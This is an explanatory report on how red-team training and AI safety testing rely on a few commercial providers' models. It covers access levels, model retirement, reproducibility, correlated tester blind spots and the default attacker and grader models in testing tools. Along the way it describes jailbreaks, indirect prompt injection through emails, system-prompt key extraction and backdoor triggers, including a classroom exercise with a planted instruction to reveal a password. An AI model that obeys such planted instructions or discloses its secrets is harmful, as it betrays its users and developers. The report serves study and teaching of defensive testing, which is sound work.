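# Dependence of AI Red-Team Training and Safety Testing on a Few Commercial Model Providers

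## What red teamers learn, and what a model provider controls

Red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its flaws. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security specialists later used it for staged break-ins, and AI companies and researchers now use it for tests of large language models, which power chatbots and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools). A red teamer might try to get a chatbot to give advice its maker wants it to withhold, or hide a command in an email to see whether an email assistant follows it.

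Anyone who wants to practise red teaming needs a model to attack, and many models run only on the computers of a provider, the company that sells or grants access to them. Does practising on models that a few providers control affect which flaws people learn to find? Does that control also limit what safety tests can detect?

### Who does it, and how they learn

People in the field disagree about what counts as red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed dozens of people from many backgrounds who attack language models, and described the practice as a non-malicious, manual activity that seeks out a model's limits. The word "manual" is now dated, because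 190 of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* automated the attack, usually by having one AI model write prompts for another.

Companies that build models employ staff to attack their own models. Contractors also do some of the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with people at outsourcing firms that test generative AI for other companies. Security firms test the applications that businesses build on models. Some exercises include crowdworkers and members of the public, and others include licensed professionals such as doctors.

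Many of the people who publish on red teaming come from universities. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and the rest included an undergraduate, a high-school student and an entrepreneur. The mix is partly due to recruitment, because the team looked for people behind public datasets and only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners it invited agreed to talk.

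Most of the 22 red teamers had come to the work recently from other fields. Six had about two years' experience, seven had one, and many had only a few months. One became interested after Reddit users posted conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another entered a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and turned the work into a research project. Their earlier training influenced how they understood red teaming. Twenty treated it as a search through all possible prompts for the ones that work, while the other two treated it as recognising offensive or contradictory text.

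Formal courses differ in how much practice they include. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course* covers planning a test, choosing techniques and reporting findings in twelve hours of live instruction, with no lab. OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* describes a staged program for companies' security staff, with hands-on labs, simulated networks and certifications. People who teach themselves can use free material such as *Foundations of AI Red Teaming*, an online module that includes a lab and assumes only basic programming and some knowledge of security.

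A hands-on exercise can involve a target model that is being tested, an attacker model that writes the attacks, and a grader model that judges whether each attack worked. In their own experiment, Feffer and colleagues ran one attacker against five target models that anyone can download, and used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader. An exercise can therefore depend on a commercial provider even when its target is a downloadable model.

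### The flaws they look for

Before testing, a red teamer chooses a threat model, which describes the system, the people who use or attack it, and the harm that could follow. The threat model limits what the exercise can find. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the example of a general chatbot with some knowledge of law. The harm requires no attacker, since a user repeats the chatbot's false legal information in court and the court fines them.

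Other flaws need an attacker. In a jailbreak, a user types an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for cases where a user overrides the application designer's instructions. NIST attributes many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

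Data leakage can mean that a model repeats private text from its training data, discloses documents that a company has connected to it, or reveals its system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's messages. Developers sometimes store passwords in the system prompt, so the security community OWASP advises them to assume that outsiders can discover its contents, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP.

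Attacks on agents can do more damage because a fooled agent can send emails or delete files. OWASP calls it "excessive agency" when a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. This ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks for applications built on language models, after prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. The ranking drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion (OWASP, 2026).

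That list has no separate heading for bias, although many red teamers test for it. A biased model treats people differently based on their group or dialect, for instance by associating speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs. Each answer may look fine on its own, so a tester has to compare many answers and know which differences matter. That takes knowledge of language, culture and law, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most company employees who do red teaming have little of it.

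Poisoning happens during training. An attacker who controls some of the training data can make a model misbehave on one subject, or plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers bad behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal. A tester who sees only the model's answers would have to guess the phrase. A model may also contain dangerous knowledge that it never shows in conversation, or have safety training so shallow that a little further training removes it. Finding either of these flaws usually requires examining or altering the model itself.

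### APIs, open weights and levels of access

Whether a tester can do that depends on how the developer has released the model. Many commercial models are available only through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its answers.

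Testers describe their level of access with three terms from software testing, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applied to AI. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inside, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or some of its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text). White-box access lets the tester see everything, including the weights, all the activations, and the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's numbers would change its results.

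Papers define access categories such as white-box and grey-box differently, so a list of what the tester can do is more informative than the label. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* counts fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for testers who can also set the goal of the training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with training data, source code and company documents.

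A provider can offer more than black-box access through an API. It can return probabilities or sell fine-tuning, and Charnock and colleagues argue that even some white-box tools could work this way without the weights leaving the company's servers. Downloading an open-weight model gives white-box access immediately, though usually without the developer's training data.

### What the provider controls

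Two documents govern an account with a provider. The usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, and it generally forbids requests for many kinds of legal output. The terms of service are the contract. As Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms, and the provider can respond by closing the account or going to court. A red-team test is often itself a request for forbidden output, so it exposes the tester to these penalties. This risk has led to proposals for "safe harbors", in which providers would promise not to penalize researchers who test in good faith.

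When a class or a safety test runs on a provider's API, the provider decides five things:

- Which model and version it serves. It can update a model, or announce its deprecation, a notice that it is retiring a version and will usually shut it down.
- Which requests it blocks. Besides the model's own refusals, many providers run a safeguard classifier, a separate, smaller model that watches requests and answers and stops those it judges dangerous.
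- What the tester can see. This may be the answer alone, or may include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities of its words. Providers have a commercial reason to hold back, because outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from those probabilities.
- The price, and the rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time.
- Whether the account continues.

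Users who download a model gain most of this control. The developer still chose the training and wrote the licence, and somebody has to pay for a computer powerful enough to run the model.

### One exercise, run two ways

Suppose a teacher wants a class to practise prompt injection safely. The students build an assistant that summarises emails, and its system prompt contains a made-up password that it must keep secret. One email contains a planted instruction to reveal the password. The students measure how often the password appears in the summary.

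| Step | Through a commercial API | On a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model | The teacher opens an account, accepts the terms, pays, and picks a model by name. The provider decides which version answers to that name. | The teacher downloads the weights under a licence and finds a machine that can run them. The file stays the same until someone replaces it. |
| Build the assistant | Students write the system prompt and the emails. The provider's safeguard classifiers may also be running, and students cannot switch them off. | Students write the same texts. No classifier runs unless the class installs one, so they can test with and without it. |
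| Attack | Students vary the wording and position of the planted instruction and send each version 50 times. Every request costs money and counts towards the rate limit. | Students send the same versions as often as the machine has time for. They can also fix the random choices the model makes, so that a run repeats. |
| Observe | Students see a summary, a refusal or an error message. Some providers add reasoning text or word probabilities. | Students see the summary, the probability of every possible next word, and the activations in each layer. |
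| Change the model | Students can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that, and only on data it accepts. | Students can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or edit its weights, and run the test again. |
| Repeat next year | The provider may have changed or withdrawn the version. | The same file is still there. |

The two versions of the exercise differ most when an attack fails. Suppose a student runs one attack 50 times and the password never appears. On the API, the model may have ignored the instruction, or a classifier may have caught it. Longpre and colleagues write that testers of commercial systems often cannot tell whether a filter stopped the request, the model declined it, or the interface cut off the answer. On the downloaded model, the student knows which filters are running because the class installed them.

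Luck is another possible explanation. If the true rate of leaking is 2%, about 36% of students who each test the model in 50 independent runs would see no leak (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A student who can see word probabilities can check more directly, because even in a run that did not leak, the password may have a small probability at the point where the summary would have printed it. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason to show these probabilities to professional evaluators, who can then estimate how a model behaves without relying only on repeated sampling.

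A downloaded model comes without the classifiers and account monitoring that surround a commercial service, which are part of what a real attacker has to get past. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers prefer to test deployed systems because millions of people use them and any flaw matters immediately. A student who has only attacked a downloaded model may know a lot about its activations but have had no practice against a commercial provider's defences.

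## How dependence on a few providers could shape what testers learn to find

A provider's control over its models could affect a tester's education in at least six ways. These depend on different assumptions about how people learn and choose their work, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Six channels

Testers practise on the models they can get, and that practice may determine which flaws they later recognise. Research on ordinary software security supports the link between experience and what testers find. Daniel Votipka, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, interviewed 25 software testers and hackers. According to *Daniel Votipka*, Swiss Cyber Storm's page about his conference talk, both groups searched in similar ways but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed. His dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to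 Software Vulnerability Discovery*, reports much the same difference between experts and non-experts. A learner who has attacked only three companies' chatbots may therefore get good at finding the weaknesses those chatbots share. This argument fails if such a learner does as well on an unfamiliar model as someone who has practised on many.

If a safeguard classifier blocks every question about making poisons, students can practise getting past the classifier, but they learn little about how the model's own refusals fail on that topic. This narrows their skills only if testing the blocked topics requires knowledge that the permitted ones do not teach. To check, a teacher could train one group only on permitted topics, then turn the classifier off and see whether they find flaws in how the model handles blocked topics as quickly as students who had practised on those topics.

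Testers cannot use some methods when a provider hides a model's internals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators with only black-box access cannot rigorously test many properties that matter for safety, even when they design their own tests. Learners with only this access cannot practise reading activations or editing weights on commercial models, but they can practise on open-weight models. The lack of access therefore matters for their training only if few of them do so, or if what they learn does not help with commercial models. It would also matter little if testers with API access alone found the same flaws as quickly as testers who could see the internals.

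Fear of losing an account may lead testers to choose safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers may choose milder attacks, or test text rather than images and tool use, because they cannot predict how a company will respond. Many start only after seeing what others have done, and copy the scope of that work. Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues, so they show how fear could narrow testing but not how often it does. If testers with guaranteed accounts chose the same subjects as everyone else, fear would not be the explanation.

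Students cannot repeat an experiment on a model that the provider has replaced. A student who finds a jailbreak on Monday may want to alter one word at a time to learn why it works, but cannot do so if the model is replaced on Tuesday. However, frequent changes might also force students to learn general methods instead of memorising prompts. If replacing models does hinder learning, students who train on a frozen model should understand their attacks better than students whose model changes.

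Providers can offer testers money, free credits or early access, and testers may look for the flaws that earn these rewards. Adan and colleagues cite researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their access at risk, even when nobody censors them. If rewards matter, the mix of flaws that testers look for should shift when a company changes what it rewards.

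### When ten testers miss the same flaw

Narrow training does less harm when testers are narrow in different ways, because one can find what another misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten testers each have a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 89% if their results are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or fail together.

| How the testers succeed or fail | Chance that all ten miss the flaw | Chance that all twenty miss it, if the team doubles |
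|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11 | 0.8^20 ≈ 0.01 |
| Together half the time, independently otherwise | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.45 | ≈ 0.41 |
| Always together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, ten testers are about as effective as three and a half independent ones, and hiring ten more barely helps. But in every row an average of two testers in ten find the flaw, so a manager who looks only at individual success rates would see no difference between the rows.

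In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in prediction models. They trained several models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Individual error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but the models that shared examples generally failed more often on the same people. Their measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For ten testers in the table, this ratio would be 1 in the top row, about 4.2 in the middle and about 7.5 at the bottom.

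Testers can miss the same flaws even if they share nothing, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the mathematics for ordinary software in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Let θ be the chance that a method misses a given fault. If two people apply the method separately, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, both people will therefore miss the same fault more often than if their misses were independent.

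With two different methods, the covariance between their miss rates replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when the faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer faults than independence predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on computer science students. Some learned to check the code of railway signalling programs, while others learned to test how the programs behaved. The final data covered 27 checkers, 36 testers and 16 planted faults. Checkers missed 70% of one type of fault and 33% of the other, while testers missed 29% and 55%. Based on these results, two checkers together would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%.

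Reading code differs from examining a model's weights, but both involve looking inside a system rather than watching its behaviour. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that hidden internals affect what testers learn to find. It gives less support to the idea that testers need a variety of models, because both groups examined the same two programs.

### What research on shared algorithms adds

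Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate in turn, using either their own ranking or a more accurate shared ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the shared ranking, although together they would hire better people if each used its own, because the second firm would then add an independent judgment.

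An attack tool could have the same effect. Suppose it always finds the same 30% of flaws, while a tester's own methods find 20%. Each tester finds more with the tool, but two testers who both use it still find only 30% between them, while two who work independently with their own methods find 36% (1 − 0.8²).

People can still use the same tool in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether systems built from one shared model fail together. In their image experiments, systems trained from scratch failed together more than systems built on the shared model. How developers adapted the model also mattered, which suggests that a shared starting point need not lead to shared failures.

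The research applies more directly when AI models write the attacks and grade the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. A grader in a red-team exercise could likewise overlook false advice from the target model.

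Adding more agents or switching provider may not help much. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together did no better than one agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Writing attacks is a different task from forecasting, so these figures cannot be applied to red-team exercises.

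### Why the real correlation is unknown

People also make the same mistakes when they work separately. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. They ran the 27 resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some students had misunderstood the same point of geometry, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities.

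Other researchers disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using several versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

If red teamers shared blind spots, that would not prove that providers caused them. Testers may have similar schooling, or some flaws may be hard to find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes another possible cause, that many exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system around it. Recruitment also matters. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers assemble the team in the same way.

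Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that these causes are hard to separate, even for AI models that have all answered the same questions. Much of the models' apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed, once the researchers accounted for differences in question difficulty. But that adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the analysis treated the questions that all the models got wrong as simply difficult. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies.

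A study of testers would have the same problem if they had all trained on the same commercial models, because a flaw they all missed would seem hard to find even if their shared training was the reason they missed it. The study would need some testers who had trained differently and a set of flaws the organisers already knew about. Published reports cannot replace such a study because they do not include flaws that everyone misses.

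### The case for practising on the same models

If most of the products testers will examine run on a few commercial models, practising on those models is good preparation, because students learn the refusals and filters they will meet at work. This argument can be made precise with a method from Littlewood and colleagues, who weight each fault by how often it causes a failure in use. By that measure, overlooking a flaw in a model that hardly anyone uses does little harm. The weights are harder to set for security flaws, because an attacker can search for a rare one and then trigger it every time.

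*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If so, a course that teaches ordinary prompting against complete products may prepare students better than one that teaches gradient-based attacks.

Shared tools can spread good methods quickly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the harm of shared algorithms. In their simulation of firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, the firms did best with a shared algorithm that averaged their estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst with an ordinary shared algorithm. An attack library that collects many teams' methods could have the same advantage, though a library of one team's favourite prompts would not.

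Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared system is also easier to inspect and correct. When a provider patches a flaw, every product that uses the patched model can benefit. Longpre and colleagues, who criticize the providers' restrictions, agree that outside discoveries help companies' own safety teams.

Competition may keep testers from all looking in the same place. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of drug companies that use the same algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent each compound, so the companies have a reason to pursue different ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. A bug bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw would give testers a similar reason to spread out, but only among the kinds of flaw that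 the company pays for.

Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to monoculture. When people choose in turn between two methods, each picking the one with the better record so far, a few unlucky early results can make them all abandon the better method if they all see the same record. Separate groups with separate records are more likely to discover which method is better. Red teamers who copy published successes could make this mistake, although Hedden and Raghavan note that a few people willing to take risks may be enough to prevent it.

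### What each side predicts

Both sides expect papers and courses to rely heavily on a few companies' models, so counting the models they use cannot settle the disagreement. The two sides make different predictions about other evidence.

| Evidence | If dependence narrows what testers find | If practice on these models suits the work |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subject | Testers avoid some serious risks because of filters or account rules, and take them up when they have protection. | Testers choose subjects by the risk to users, and protection changes little. |
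| Deeper access | Testers who can examine or alter a model find important flaws that API users miss in the same time. | The extra flaws are few, or rarely matter in deployed products. |
| Unfamiliar models | Testers who trained on one company's models do much worse on others. | Most of their skill carries over. |
| Shared misses | Testers who trained on the same models miss the same flaws more often than testers with varied training, even after allowing for difficulty. | Difficulty and general background explain the overlap. |
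| Real attacks | Attackers often use kinds of flaw that training and company rewards leave out. | Attackers mostly use kinds of flaw that testers already look for. |

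## Counts of the models used in published research

Counts of the models used in published papers show how much research a provider's decisions can affect. The largest count covers computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's conferences and journals.

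They gave the text of each paper, without its bibliography, to Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 and asked it to list every model run for the paper. Models that were only cited did not count, and each entry needed a quotation from the paper as evidence. They then used fixed rules to merge different spellings and sort the models into closed models (which outsiders can use only through a company's service), open-weight models, and older language models such as BERT.

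The researchers checked 425 entries against the 100 papers they came from and found 94.6% of the entries accurate. This check catches wrong entries but not models that Gemma missed. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second model, Qwen, and its results matched Gemma's 96.7% of the time. That makes large omissions less likely, though both could have made the same omissions.

### Closed and open-weight models

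Since the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, nearly half of the papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The table converts the shares Dong and colleagues found into counts per 1,000 typical papers from this period.

| Papers that use | Share | Out of 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model from one of the three companies | 47.8% of all papers | 478 |
| An OpenAI model | 95% of closed-model papers | about 456 |
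| A closed version since deprecated | 71.6% of closed-model papers | about 342 |
| A closed version already shut down | 34.3% of closed-model papers | about 164 |
| Only shut-down versions, among their closed models | 6.6% of closed-model papers | about 31 |
| An open-weight model | 53.6% of all papers | 536 |

The rows showing shares of closed-model papers are approximate because they include a few hundred papers from before 2023. Google's closed models appear in about a quarter as many papers as OpenAI's, and Anthropic's appear in about a sixth as many.

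Open-weight models appear in more papers than closed ones, but their use is also concentrated. Models from Meta, mostly its Llama family, appear in two thirds of the papers that use open-weight models. Most of the open-weight models used are small, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions for which Dong and colleagues could determine a size. In 2026 the largest open-weight models, with over 70 billion parameters, were less evenly spread across institutions than any other type, probably because they need expensive computers. Researchers who avoid commercial providers therefore often work with models much smaller than the ones the public uses.

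Dong and colleagues did not record which role each model played, so their counts don't show how much a paper depended on a closed model. A paper counts once whether GPT-4o was the target of its attacks, the grader of every answer or one row in a comparison. Researchers could drop that row and lose little, but without the grader they would have to score everything again.

### Trends by year and country

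No count by year covers red-teaming papers alone. For computational linguistics, Dong and colleagues give yearly figures for the three main conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL):

| Year | Closed model | Open-weight model | Older language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 23% | 82% |
| 2024 | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 2025 | 65% | 82% | 44% |
| 2026, to June | 65% | 88% | 31% |

The share of papers using closed models has barely changed since 2024, while the share using open-weight models has kept rising. In 2026, at least 53% of papers used both kinds (65 + 88 − 100), so most of the researchers who use commercial models at these conferences also work with models they could download.

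Between 2023 and 2026, about 56% of papers from the United States and China used a closed model, compared with 34% from Germany, 32% from India and 25% from France. Chinese researchers used open-weight models more often than American researchers (68% against 57%). In 2025, researchers in richer countries tended to use more open-weight models, while the link between wealth and closed models was weaker and could have been chance. Dong and colleagues suggest that a university can use a paid API without buying its own computers. A provider's restrictions could therefore matter most to testers who cannot afford to run a large model themselves.

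### How quickly models disappear

Retirement affects so many papers partly because some versions are short-lived. Dong and colleagues compiled the dates from the companies' documentation. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 preview in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about a year, with eleven weeks' notice. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw code-davinci-002, a code-writing model. The first version of GPT-4, however, lasted three years.

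The number of papers using a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Much of the rise probably came on 22 April 2026, when OpenAI announced it would retire six versions that researchers had used, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It scheduled their shutdown for 23 October. The 34.3% figure for shut-down models dates from June, so the share is now higher if OpenAI kept to its schedule. Governments can also suspend access to a model, as the US government did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

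These shares are uncertain because only 14% of closed-model mentions give an exact version. When authors wrote only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues assigned the retirement date of the model family, reasoning that companies usually retire a whole family together. Their own list of dates includes exceptions. For example, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4's second version to shut down seven months after the first. They call their totals lower bounds because they could not match many vague names, such as "ChatGPT", to any version.

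Researchers also stop using models that still work. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter with each later year of release and differed little between open and closed models. Openness does matter for repeating old work, because a saved copy of an open-weight model still runs.

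### Attempts to repeat published experiments

Retired models are only one obstacle to repeating an experiment, and often not the main one. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of the 18, and repeated each up to 30 times within a budget of $500 per study. Two of the five reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce.

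The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between languages. The original article reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs correctly 79.9% of the time, but the average over 15 new runs was about 52%. The article did not name the version of GPT-4, so the new team had to pick one. The difference could come from the model, the set-up or both.

Most of the obstacles came from the authors, not OpenAI. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Among the 18 promising articles, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software, each affecting six articles. Five had problems with retired models, the only obstacle that Angermeir and colleagues consider specific to commercial models. Two of those five could still be partly run on newer model versions.

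Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share providing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period. They based this estimate on success rates from an earlier study of 22 papers and did not rerun the experiments. The estimate also does not account for whether the models are still available, so a paper that shares all its materials may still be impossible to repeat.

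A repeated test can mislead if the provider has since trained the model on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year after ChatGPT's launch. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, exposing about 4.7 million examples from 263 test sets to OpenAI. The company's policy allowed it to train on messages sent through the website but not on those sent through the API. If an old jailbreak fails on a newer model, the provider may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the model may only have learned to refuse that particular prompt.

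Dong and colleagues want authors to report each model's exact version and retirement date, and to plan for when it is no longer available by publishing its raw answers or naming an open-weight substitute. None of the four existing checklists they compared includes a retirement date or such a plan. Published answers would only partly help red teamers, who could regrade them but could not test a changed attack on the retired model.

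### Security and red-teaming papers

Computational linguistics is much broader than red teaming and includes translation and summarising. Nobody seems to have published a count of target models limited to jailbreak, red-teaming or safety papers. The nearest is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, about half of them on the security or safety of language models. It found that 53 papers did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work, and that 34 applied findings from particular models to other models without enough evidence.

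An attack experiment by the same team shows why the exact version matters. They put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the next. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have used either version, though one leaked the key more than three times as often as the other. OpenAI scheduled both versions for shutdown in autumn 2026.

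Downloaded models can vary just as much. People often use compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely to fit on a smaller machine. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time with one compressed copy of Meta's CodeLlama and 58% with another from a different source, compressed to the same number of bits. A teacher who wants the same exercise next year needs to keep the exact file, not just the model's name.

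Individual studies suggest that jailbreak researchers often choose small open-weight models. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) tested Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo because security researchers commonly used them. It left out GPT-4 because of the cost, after early tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo had taken 79,314 queries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These choices fit a 2024 remark that red teaming was concentrated on Llama and ChatGPT, but two studies are too few to show how common such choices are.

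The counts point to a problem that providers' rules alone do not explain. Researchers were still attacking Llama 2, a 2023 model, in 2026. Using the same old model makes it easier to compare new attacks with earlier ones, and some attacks need access to the weights. But a researcher who uses only such models gets little practice against current commercial defences, even if no provider has refused a request or closed an account.

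Papers are also an imperfect guide to what people learn. Most of the red teamers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were PhD students, so for some people writing papers is part of the training. Others learn from courses, competitions or their jobs and never publish. A published experiment also leaves out most of the practice that came before it. For example, a student might spend months attacking a free chatbot and then write a paper about Llama.

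The evidence is better on the models that grade attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and journals. To judge the answers, 39 papers used a classifier, most often Meta's downloadable Llama Guard, 35 used a language model, and only 13 used humans. Some papers combined methods.

The choice of grader can determine which flaws a tester sees. Wan and colleagues applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3, which one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The human labels showed almost no difference between the two models. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also missed 35 of the 48 attacks the researcher had counted as successful. Twenty-three of those were requests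 for misinformation, which the classifier has no category for.

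## The models behind courses, practice sites and testing tools

People who learn red teaming often practise on models that a teacher or toolmaker has chosen. In courses with labs, such as OffSec's, the lab builders choose the target model. Organisers choose it for the short hands-on sessions that some academic conferences run for a few dozen people, including people with no technical background.

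A popular testing tool can reach far more people than one class. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used their tool, Promptfoo, and that 130,000 use it each month. Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are free, open-source tools that automate attacking a model and judging its answers.

Microsoft's *2. Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)* describes a simple version of the process. An OpenAI model writes a prompt, PyRIT sends it to the target, and a scorer decides whether the answer achieves the tester's objective. The OpenAI model keeps writing new prompts until one succeeds or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

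### The default models

A tester can aim any of the three tools at a commercial model, a downloaded one or a complete application. The tools differ more in which models write the attacks and grade the answers.

| Tool and owner | Attacker | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo (OpenAI) | GPT-5 by default | The same setting controls both roles |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Varies by attack. Two of them use small downloadable models by default. | Llama 3 70B, through NVIDIA's service, for attacks that need a language model as grader |
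| PyRIT (Microsoft) | The user's choice. Microsoft's example uses a version of GPT-4o on Azure. | The user's choice of another model, the attacker model again, or a simple rule such as a keyword search |

Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* includes a sample set-up in which GPT-5 is also the target. A beginner who copies it and leaves the other settings unchanged could end up with one model writing the attacks, answering them and grading the answers.

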